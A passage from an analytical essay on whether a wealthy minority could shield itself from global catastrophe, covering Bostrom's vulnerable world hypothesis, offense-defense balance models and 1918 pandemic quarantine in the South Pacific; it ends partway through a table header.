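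| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something hugely destructive |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many people have incentives to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up |

In the Type-0 example, a physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet into strange matter, a hypothetical dense form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but Bostrom worries that such a calculation could contain a mistake. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 that American scientists expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute.

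A rich minority that owns the only accelerator powerful enough for the experiment can protect the whole planet by waiting to run it. Bostrom adds that waiting works only if less careful people don't soon get the same technology. Shielding would not protect the minority, because the experiment would destroy the planet.

Bostrom writes that one actor's decision to be more cautious would do "basically nothing" against a Type 1 vulnerability. He argues that if a single malicious release could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without safeguards, however good its reasons. He compares such a state, even if otherwise admirably run, to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule applied to states instead of landowners.

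The exception is the early period of a technology, when using it still takes rare skills or equipment. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own synthesis machines. A minority that owned those companies would control a much larger share of the danger than of the world's wealth. Its control would last only until the technology became easy enough for outsiders to use without the companies.

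In the Type-2a example, whichever nuclear power attacks first can destroy the other's weapons and survive relatively unharmed. A group that gives up its weapons only makes itself safer to attack, and Bostrom writes that one actor's caution "may not help much". Spending can help more. During the Cold War, missile submarines reassured each superpower that it could strike back after an attack, which made attacking less tempting for both. But some protective measures made everyone less safe. A side that built enough hardened missile silos could strike back after an attack, but it also threatened the other side with a first strike.

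Only a few actors matter in this case, so changing the attitude of even one or two could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom notes that a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. A minority's money may therefore achieve more through diplomacy in this case than it would against thousands of unknown individuals.

In the Type-2b example, the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world warms by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. Bostrom again thinks one actor's caution would do almost nothing. If the minority caused a tenth of emissions and warming were proportional to emissions, eliminating its share would reduce a rise of 18 °C to about 16 °C. The minority could instead spend the money on cooled buildings and indoor farms, which would protect its own members while the equipment and supplies lasted.

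The group might also pay other people to stop. Bostrom imagines a harmful act that saves each person who does it a fraction of their annual income, and guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half the world. A group with a tenth of the world's income could offer everyone else 1% of their income, at a cost of 9% of its own. The protection would be a non-excludable good that a minority could afford to buy alone. The group would still need to check that people kept the bargain, and they could ask for more once they realized how much the group wanted the deal.

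### Fewer would-be destroyers

Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual is more likely to cut the Type-1 risk by 5% or 10% than by half, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. It would take about 1,200 attackers to reach the 15% threshold if each could kill a million people, but only two if each could kill a billion. Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one.

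Suppose all A people in the residual are able to attack, and the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) up to some ceiling above A. The chance that A attackers are enough is then proportional to log A. Halving A from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers log₁₀ A from 3.90 to 3.60, which cuts the risk by just under 8%. If a minority perfectly polices its own tenth of the world, A falls from 8,000 to 7,200, which cuts the risk by about 1%.

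Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more hopeful about this approach. He points out that the residual's membership isn't fixed, and proposes that totalitarian movements and regimes create a significant part of it by radicalizing people. He also thinks that even Type-1 attacks probably need a minimum number of people working together, in which case a smaller residual would at least delay them. But his evidence is slight. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, and he doesn't estimate its size.

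Ćirković's other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid developing them. A wealthy minority could pay for such a map by itself, and one good map could serve the whole world, as one successful vaccine can. But the map could also help the apocalyptic residual find dangerous technologies. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous information, and that it lowers the risk only if someone acts on the findings.

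### Surveillance for $140 a year

Bostrom concludes that the world can get general protection against black balls only by combining extremely effective preventive policing with strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag, whose name is deliberately Orwellian, has cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officials review anything suspicious and can send the police.

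He writes that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. The $140 figure is hypothetical, not an estimate of the current cost. At that price, a group that produced a tenth of the world's output could pay to monitor everyone with less than a tenth of its income.

A rich minority might be able to afford the system, but other countries would have to let it watch their citizens, and it can't force them to. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one superpower could meet his requirement if it became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. So more resources may hardly improve a group's safety against a Type-1 threat that spreads everywhere until the group is strong enough to make rules for the world, at which point it is no longer a minority in the relevant sense.

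Waiting for a clear warning may not work either. A blogger might explain how to misuse a newly published laboratory result, leaving only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system would take many years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off.

Bostrom says that universal surveillance would be needed if a biotechnological black ball let a single malicious act kill billions, and that the strength of the case depends on how probable the hypothesis is. Critics sometimes take him to be recommending surveillance for the world as it is. A reader commenting on Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that Bostrom's claim is narrower.

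### Devastation leaves most people alive

A well-shielded minority might survive even if the hypothesis is true. An event that just reached Bostrom's threshold for deaths would kill 15% of people. If the deaths were spread at random, a group with no shield would lose about that share of its members, and one with good shelters and stores might lose far fewer. The economic form of devastation need not kill anyone directly.

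Bostrom set the bar this low because he wanted to know whether the default outcome would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. He thought that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. His question was about what humanity should accept, but a minority deciding whether to rely on its own defences needs to know how many of its members would survive.

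He also defines an existential version, the x-VWH, in which the default outcome is the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent ruin of its potential. This comes much closer to showing that a minority can't save itself, since extinction would kill even people in bunkers. But that potential can be permanently ruined while people are still alive, for example under a world dictatorship that never ends.

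The existential version also needs much more evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks a catastrophe into separate questions about what starts it, what spreads it, what limits it, how it affects the survivors and what would permanently prevent recovery. Research on accidents and power grids can help answer the first few. But evidence that a failure can spread, or even that it can cause a long disruption, does not show that humanity could never recover.

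This should give the minority only limited comfort, because a vulnerable world can stay vulnerable after a catastrophe. In "easy nukes", survivors would remember how the bomb worked and could build it again as soon as they had relearned how to make glass and batteries. If ten catastrophes each killed 15% of people at random, someone exposed to all ten would have about a 20% chance of surviving. A shield that cut the risk of death in each catastrophe to 5% would raise that chance to about 60%. The survivors might also lose much of their wealth, since a fortune in computer chips or company shares is worth little without suppliers and customers.

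### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He noted that many people in the technology industry believed small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs, computer hacking and other means, but he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. One reader objected that someone who steals a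 weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

This is evidence against the view that lone attackers have been growing steadily more dangerous, and a reason to use low figures for the present risk. It is weaker evidence about technologies that nobody has invented yet. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, so the inhabitants would have no record of past fires to learn from. Once they understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could start a fire that spread through the sand and consumed everything in its path. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example only has to be possible.

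Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, and that people tend to judge it by intuitions from their own fields. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) suggests asking how vulnerable the world is instead of whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors, at much lower cost. Hanson asked for a data series, and Nielsen offers an informed judgement instead.

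Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme and unlikely scenarios can favour less governance as well as more, and he saw no easy way to weigh them against each other.

### How many people would do it?

A technology poses a Type-1 danger only if someone both wants to use it for mass destruction and can. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), people with the motive rarely have the deep biological expertise and the resources to build and use a lethal weapon. If one in a thousand of the 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual had the skill, there would be eight such people in the world, and a good police force might find them. Bostrom replies that groups with the motive have tried. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

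AI may raise the share of the residual with enough skill. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that renting a powerful AI system gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. If that share rose from one in a thousand to one in ten, the eight people would become 800.

For years, biologists expected the hands-on knowledge that comes only from laboratory work to keep amateurs out, and so far it has. The podcast host Robert Wiblin said that this reassurance was crumbling in his introduction to an interview recorded in January 2026. AI models scored 45% on a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, while leading human virologists scored 22%, even on questions from their own chosen specialities. The test measures knowledge about laboratory work, so it doesn't show that an amateur with an AI system could do the work. Transformer also considers the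 evidence behind the most serious warnings limited.

### When the cure is the danger

Bostrom discusses the dangers of stronger policing and global governance only briefly, because he considers them already well known. He concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one. Even an unused surveillance system would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone might later use it to impose totalitarian rule. Ćirković adds that surveillance could create a vicious circle by leading gradually to totalitarianism, which would radicalize more people and enlarge the residual that the surveillance was meant to control.

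These dangers, like a pandemic, matter to a minority because it might not be able to escape them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. Econlib's *What the Future* (2005) argues that totalitarian states have depended on finding loyal successors, and that the example of freer countries tends to demoralize the candidates. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to compete with its example, so it might last much longer. A wealthy group that paid for universal surveillance could therefore reduce one danger it can't escape and create another.

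Nielsen has asked whether people could design a surveillance system that would stop catastrophes, with strong guarantees that it would also protect liberty. So far this is only a proposal. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in 2025 that discussions of the vulnerable-world hypothesis too often assume a single dominant power that watches everyone. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Buterin preferred defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt down all the wolves. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had not yet read Buterin's piece, doubted that defences would arrive in time. He pointed out that even after Covid-19, the world neither stopped laboratory research that gives pathogens new abilities nor invested massively in fast defences.

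Fire safety is a more encouraging precedent. Nielsen notes that as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it, including safer materials, alarms and building inspections, and that nobody tries to solve the problem of fire by making matches safe. A fire-resistant building mainly protects its owner, though it also protects the neighbours somewhat. A wealthy minority could buy itself much of this kind of protection if defence costs little enough compared with attack.

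## The offense-defense balance as the price of survival

Political scientists call the relative cost of attack and defence the offense-defense balance. They mostly use it to explain why states go to war, but a group that knows the balance can also work out how much it must spend to survive an attacker of a given size.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. He also asked whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to wait, but later writers have mostly treated that as a separate question. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) built on the first question and defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the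 forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1, which favours the defender.

The price of survival is easier to see with the fraction upside down. Let k be what a defender must spend for each unit an attacker spends, so that k is one third in this example. A defender who spends D then holds out against an attacker who spends A if

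D ≥ kA

Suppose an attacker controls 0.1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on the attack. A group with 10% has a hundred times as much, so it is safe if k is 100 or less. A group with 99% is safe if k is 990 or less.

| k | Group with 10% | Group with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | Safe |
| 50 | Safe | Safe |
| 500 | Defeated | Safe |
| 5,000 | Defeated | Defeated |

If k is 5, the group that owns almost the whole world is no safer than the group that owns a tenth of it, and if k is 5,000, both lose. The larger share makes a difference only when k is between 100 and 990. Safety therefore depends on whether a group's share of resources passes a threshold, and doesn't rise in proportion to the share.

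These figures assume that the defenders also spend everything they have. An attacker who wants to destroy civilization may be willing to do that, but defenders who want to go on living in it are not. If the group with 10% spends a twentieth of its wealth on defence, it is safe only up to a k of 5.

A small group can survive a much larger enemy if k is low. The 10% group could hold out against the other 90% of the world combined if k were one ninth or less. Jervis thought something like this had happened when fortifications were strong, because small states could then hold off larger ones or make conquest too expensive to attempt.

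Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, warned against confusing the offense-defense balance with the balance of power. In the inequality above, D and A describe the balance of power, and k describes the offense-defense balance. Scholars usually say that tanks favoured attackers in the 1930s, but they also say that defenders had the advantage on the tank-heavy Cold War front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Germany may simply have learned to use tanks before its neighbours did, and a k calculated for skilled defenders is of little use to a group that hasn't acquired the skill. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, similarly argue that drones can help Taiwan defend itself, but only if it can buy them at a reasonable price and keep producing them.

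The damage an attack does per dollar is also a poor guide to k. In *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, Maxwell Tabarrok imagines $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. Each dollar of attack does a million dollars of damage, but if $1 million of jamming equipment would stop the drones, k is only 100. Tabarrok concludes that shifts in the balance partly correct themselves, because more expensive defences become worth buying when a new weapon threatens more value. This works for a navy that can afford the equipment, but a group facing extinction would already spend all it had, so higher stakes can't increase its D.

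### How sharp the threshold is

In real conflicts, a defender just below the threshold sometimes wins and one just above it sometimes loses. Economists describe this with contest success functions, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain as functions that turn the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning and losing. A common version, the ratio form, gives the defender's chance of holding out as

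P = D^m / (D^m + (kA)^m)

When D equals kA, the chance is 50% whatever the value of m. The exponent m determines how quickly the chance changes on either side of that point.

| Defender's spending | Chance if m = 1 | Chance if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of kA | 33% | 6% |
| Equal to kA | 50% | 50% |
| Twice kA | 67% | 94% |
| Ten times kA | 91% | 99.99% |

As m increases, the curve gets closer to a sharp threshold. At m = 4, an extra dollar of defence does the most good when the defender has about 88% of kA. At m = 1, each dollar does less good than the one before.

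Real security therefore takes much more of a group's resources than the simple inequality suggests. Suppose the group with 10% of the world's resources wants a 99% chance of holding out against the attacker with 0.1%. If m is 4, it must spend about 3.2 times kA, which it can do only if k is at most about 32. If m is 1, it must spend 99 times kA, so k can't be much above 1. Even the group with 99% of the world's resources can reach a 99% chance when m is 1 only if k is at most 10.

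Resources buy safety almost in proportion only when m is 1 and the group will almost certainly lose. For example, a group that can spend only a hundredth of kA has about a 1% chance of surviving, and doubling its spending raises that to about 2%.

### When both sides spend more

In the ratio form, doubling both budgets leaves the odds unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), doubt that real attacks work this way. A wall along half of a border is easy to go around, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defenders would have done better if both sides had been given twice the resources.

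Their model of a ground invasion has a front with a fixed number of points where an attacker might break through. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from each army, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker packs its soldiers into as few points as possible.

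| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row. As both grow, the attacker benefits at first, because it can force its way through more gaps. Further growth helps the defender, who eventually has enough soldiers everywhere to stop an attack.

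Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of software flaws. Attackers gain a "zero day" when they find a flaw that the defenders have not found. If a system has N flaws, both sides search at random and each unit of effort finds one flaw, the attackers can expect this many zero days:

A × (N − D) / N

The formula holds as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. With 100 flaws, attackers can expect 9 zero days if each side puts in 10 units of effort, 25 if each puts in 50, and none if each puts in 100.

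The same formula gives a value for k. Suppose the defenders want to keep the expected number of zero days down to one.

| Attackers' effort | Effort the defenders need | k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | 98 | 2 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 |

Defenders must spend far more than a weak attacker does to stop it, because they have to find half of all the flaws to guard against someone who will find two. Stopping an attacker who makes fifty times the effort costs only about twice as much. Once a group can afford to find all 100 flaws, no attacker in the model can harm it, however rich. The cost of finding them all depends on the size of the system, and the group's share of the world's resources matters only because it determines whether the group can pay.

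Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early stage gap exploitation and the later one defensive saturation. They identify four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- A defender who covers a point fully can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point with much weaker coverage.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one of them.

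Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose an interceptor destroys its target 80% of the time and a missile that gets through hits the ship half the time. If the attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires one interceptor at each, one missile will hit the ship on average. With 100 of each, ten will. To keep the average to one hit or fewer, the defender needs three interceptors per missile against 100 missiles and four against 1,000, so k rises with the size of the attack. The defender can't keep adding interceptors, because they would eventually get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain.

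Saturation may also be out of reach for software. In a system with a million flaws, two sides that each find 100 will almost never find the same ones, so nearly all of the attackers' discoveries will be usable. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect progress in AI and robotics to act much like larger budgets on both sides, favouring attackers at first and defenders later, if the defenders ever reach saturation. They left attacks with pathogens for later work.

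### Many attempts against a good shield

A defense that stops 90% of catastrophes protects its owner fairly well if the rest of the world starts about one per decade. If the rest of the world starts ten per decade, the chance of stopping them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, studied this problem for cyberattacks on computer networks with several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. An attack succeeds only if it gets through all n layers, and each layer fails with probability p. If attackers make N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

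L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Suppose each layer fails one time in ten.

| Attempts | 3 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |

Three layers that together stop 999 attempts in a thousand will still probably fail against a thousand attempts. But the main lesson Lohn draws from the formula is that defenders can keep up with an exponential increase in attacks by adding layers at a steady rate, because each extra layer makes up for ten times as many attempts. If every layer costs about the same, an attacker who spends ten times as much forces the defender to buy only one more layer. This is about the most favourable price a group with limited resources could hope for.

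Weaker layers of defence make the balance less favourable to the defender. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time, and ten layers reduce the chance that any of five attacks succeeds to about 0.1%. Each extra layer offsets only a 2.3-fold increase in attacks, so offsetting a millionfold increase would require about 16 more layers.

The calculation also holds only if the layers fail independently. If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a weakness that all the layers share, there is at least a 63% chance that one or more of 10,000 attempts will succeed, however many layers there are. A defender has to look for shared weaknesses, because buying more of the same protection won't remove them.

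The attempts must also be independent, and today they often aren't. If a computer worm tries the same trick a million times and fails once, it will usually fail every time. Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt different, or let attackers learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker who has broken a layer once can get through it every time afterwards. If there are three layers and each fails one time in ten, this attacker would get through all three after about 27 failed attempts, whereas one who learned nothing would typically need about a thousand.

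The layers only delay attackers who learn, so the defender has to catch them before they break through every layer. Lohn considers 100,000 separate attackers facing 15 layers that each take an average of 20 attempts to break. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, and each time removes the attacker and repairs the damage, the chance that anyone gets through is less than 5%. Doubling the chance of noticing to 10% reduces the chance that anyone gets through to about one in 100 million. Doubling the number of layers, or the number of attempts needed to break each one, would help about as much. Lohn acknowledges that real systems are messier than these formulas.

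### Has the balance changed much before?

If k had stayed roughly constant through past technological revolutions, a group could plan its defences with some confidence. Tabarrok (2023) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that the balance has been remarkably stable. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of the world's people killed in war each year varied greatly but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed defences. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable increase in biological attacks.

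Tabarrok's tentative explanation was that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacks easier therefore helps attackers but also makes them easier to attack.

War deaths are a poor measure of k, though. O'Keefe's 2024 reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, pointed out that strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. The death rate could therefore stay level while k changed a lot. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, gave the example of castles, which favoured defenders until cannons cancelled that advantage. NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes the historical balance as constantly shifting.

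Fearon's work supports the critics. He took long wars of attrition between equal opponents as evidence that defence was stronger, and short wars with decisive battles as evidence that attack was. By this test, defence dominated in Europe from 1648 to 1789 and attack grew stronger between 1815 and 1914. But wars were less frequent and less destructive in the later period. Fearon's explanation is that when attack is strong, a war is more likely to end in total victory or defeat, so a ruler who starts one risks losing power. In the earlier period, rulers could fight over their borders with little fear of losing their capitals.

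The worst wars may also matter more than the average. O'Keefe noted that in Tabarrok's data no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, while several in each later century did. A reader offered another explanation, that modern wars involve more of the planet at once. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but barely affected the world total.

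A brief advantage can let an attacker end a society permanently. O'Keefe observed that history is full of states that completely dominated or destroyed others, and that it is little comfort to the victims if the conqueror later loses its advantage. A group that wants to survive needs enough resources for the highest k it will ever face, so a stable average k doesn't help it much.

Tabarrok's explanation also leaves out the apocalyptic residual. As Wei Dai commented, a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease has nothing to defend. The pseudonymous writer Gwern added that the historical record can't include weapons that nobody chose to build. Bombs far larger than any tested appear to be technically feasible, but states have had no use for a weapon that would ruin the land they live on. The historical evidence gives fairly good reason to doubt that the next technology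 will let states conquer one another at will, but much less reason to expect safety from a few people who don't care what happens to themselves.

### When easier attack leaves states better off

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states suffer as attack becomes easier, as most scholars have assumed, but only up to a point. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The defender wins with probability D / (D + kA), which is the ratio form with m = 1.

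When k is very low, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, so both states stay at peace and spend little on arms. As k rises, each must spend more to deter the other, which leaves less for everything else. Eventually neither can afford enough arms to keep the peace, and they go to war. Once k is above 1, however, further increases make the states better off on average, so a graph of their welfare against k is U-shaped. Their welfare is highest when k is lowest and defence is strongest.

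Welfare recovers partly because extra arms matter less when the first strike decides the war. If both armies are the same size and k is 1, adding 1% to one raises its chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point. If k is 9, the gain is less than a tenth of a point, so each state spends less on its army. The wars are also shorter and less destructive, because an attack is more likely to be decisive than to stall.

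Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and better-organized armies then let three successive leaders unify the country, and a long peace began around 1600. China's Warring States period ended similarly, when improved siege methods helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years.

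The result holds only if war isn't too destructive. If even certain victory isn't worth the destruction, neither state attacks, and the right-hand side of the U disappears. States must also care enough about the present not to put everything they have into arms. Leaders have often expected a quick victory and got a long, deadly war, as Iraq's did when they invaded Iran in 1980. Bressler and colleagues add that a peaceful federation would bring the benefits of unification without the war.

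The U offers limited reassurance to a group that wants to survive, because welfare here is the total for both states and the loser of the war is eliminated. Two equal states that attack each other at the same moment each have a 50% chance of elimination, however high k is. The total improves only because the winner has spent less on arms and fighting. The peace that follows also depends on there being only two states, so that one victory removes every threat, whereas defeating one member of the apocalyptic residual leaves thousands of others.

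### More than one balance

So far k has been a single number, but a group usually faces several attackers with different aims. The Course Correct, in a 2026 essay on reducing catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, calls the idea of a single offense-defense balance a misconception. The essay describes three imaginary countries: flat Countryland, mountainous Nationplace, and Stateground, which has long coasts.

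Countryland must spend three times as much as Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory, so k is one third for Nationplace's defence. If Countryland wants all of the territory, it might only need to match Nationplace's spending, because Nationplace's small population would be spread too thin. k would then rise to 1 without any change in technology.

The balance also depends on who attacks. If Nationplace has built its army for attack and Countryland's plains are exposed, Countryland may have to spend six times as much as Nationplace to defend itself. In the essay, the compound balance is the product of the k values for the two directions, which here is 1/3 × 6 = 2. A result above 1 means that both countries do relatively better by attacking than by defending. This includes Countryland, even though it is at a disadvantage either way.

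Countryland responds by building impenetrable walls along its borders with both neighbours, which lowers its k against Nationplace from 6 to 1. The compound balance falls to one third, and both countries have reason to defend rather than attack.

Stateground, however, has a secret stockpile of highly transmissible pathogens. It had never used them against Countryland because it feared the disease would spread back to its own people, whom it was too poor to protect. Countryland's walls now provide that protection, so a biological attack has become much safer for Stateground, and the compound balance between the two countries might rise to 50.

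The essay suggests the geometric mean of the two compound balances as one possible measure for the whole system. This gives √(1/3 × 50), or about 4, so the system favours attack even though the walls worked as intended against Nationplace. The Course Correct treats the right way to combine balances as an open question, and the mean can mislead. If better defences lowered the compound balance with Nationplace to 1/100, the mean would fall to about 0.7 and appear to favour defence, although Stateground's pathogens would be as dangerous as before. For a group that can be destroyed only once, the worst balance matters more than the average, for the same reason that the lowest dike mattered on Anarchia.

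The Course Correct uses the story to argue against developing defensive technologies without asking who will respond and how. Countryland could have allied with Stateground, or spent the money on protection from disease instead of walls. The example is contrived because it requires an enemy deterred only by fear of infecting itself and a wall that stops a contagious disease. If such a wall were possible, it would protect Countryland from an accidental outbreak in Stateground, but it would also protect Stateground from an outbreak it had deliberately started in Countryland.

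## Pandemics and how far part of the world can shield itself

Pandemics are the best-documented test of whether part of the world can protect itself from a catastrophe that began elsewhere, because some populations have tried. The sea has stopped contagious disease from reaching a few islands.

### The two Samoas

In 1918 the United States governed the eastern Samoan islands and New Zealand governed the western ones. That November the steamer *Talune* brought influenza from Auckland to Western Samoa, and 19–22% of the people there died. This was the worst death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic, according to *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008). On 23 November, nearby American Samoa began quarantining arrivals for five days. Influenza didn't reach it until 1920 and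 caused no recorded deaths. If American Samoa had lost a fifth of its roughly 8,000 people, as Western Samoa did, about 1,600 would have died.

McLeod and colleagues found records of border control for 11 of 25 South Pacific jurisdictions. They counted a quarantine as strict if officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them ashore, and four places met that standard.

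| Place | Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

The comparison probably overstates the effect of quarantine. New Zealand had no systematic border control, yet its death rate was a seventh of Fiji's. Poverty, crowding and immunity from earlier outbreaks may all have mattered, and McLeod and colleagues couldn't separate their effects using the surviving records. Comparing mainland Australia with New Zealand is fairer because they had similar standards of living. Australia's death rate was about a third of New Zealand's.

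The islands mostly delayed influenza rather than escaping it. It reached mainland Australia around the end of 1918, Tasmania in August 1919 and New Caledonia in 1921. According to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji were the only Pacific area known to have escaped entirely. But influenza seems to have done less harm where it arrived late. Tasmania's chief health officer thought the infection was milder there than on the mainland, and the virus may have weakened by then, though the evidence for this is thin.

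Australia protected New Caledonia by holding ships bound for the territory for seven days before they left port. An outbound quarantine protects the ships' destinations, so outsiders benefit from it much as they would from prevention at the source.

Most countries that tried to keep influenza out in 1918 failed. *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from that pandemic, explains that they either acted after the virus had arrived or let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms. Britain and South Africa dismissed maritime quarantine as impractical. Fiji and Tahiti routinely released passengers who seemed well, some of whom carried the virus ashore.

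Remoteness and advance warning were not enough either. Alaska's government knew of the danger in early October 1918. At Cape Nome, a health officer lifted the quarantine on a steamship's passengers early after seeing no symptoms among them, and the first death followed. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* suggests that a passenger without symptoms may have brought the virus in, since people can pass on influenza a day or two before they feel ill.

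Slow travel helped the islands that succeeded. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* notes that ships had often been at sea so long that any outbreak on board was over before they reached port, and that authorities could make them anchor offshore. By 2009, commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* therefore described timely quarantine as unrealistic for most of them.

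### Three closed borders

That judgement proved too pessimistic. In 2020 Samoa, Tonga and Kiribati stopped almost all passenger flights, and none had a large Covid-19 outbreak until 2022. Three much bigger and richer island societies did something similar.

| | Closed to most foreigners | Reopened | Confirmed Covid-19 deaths by end of 2021 | Deaths per million people |
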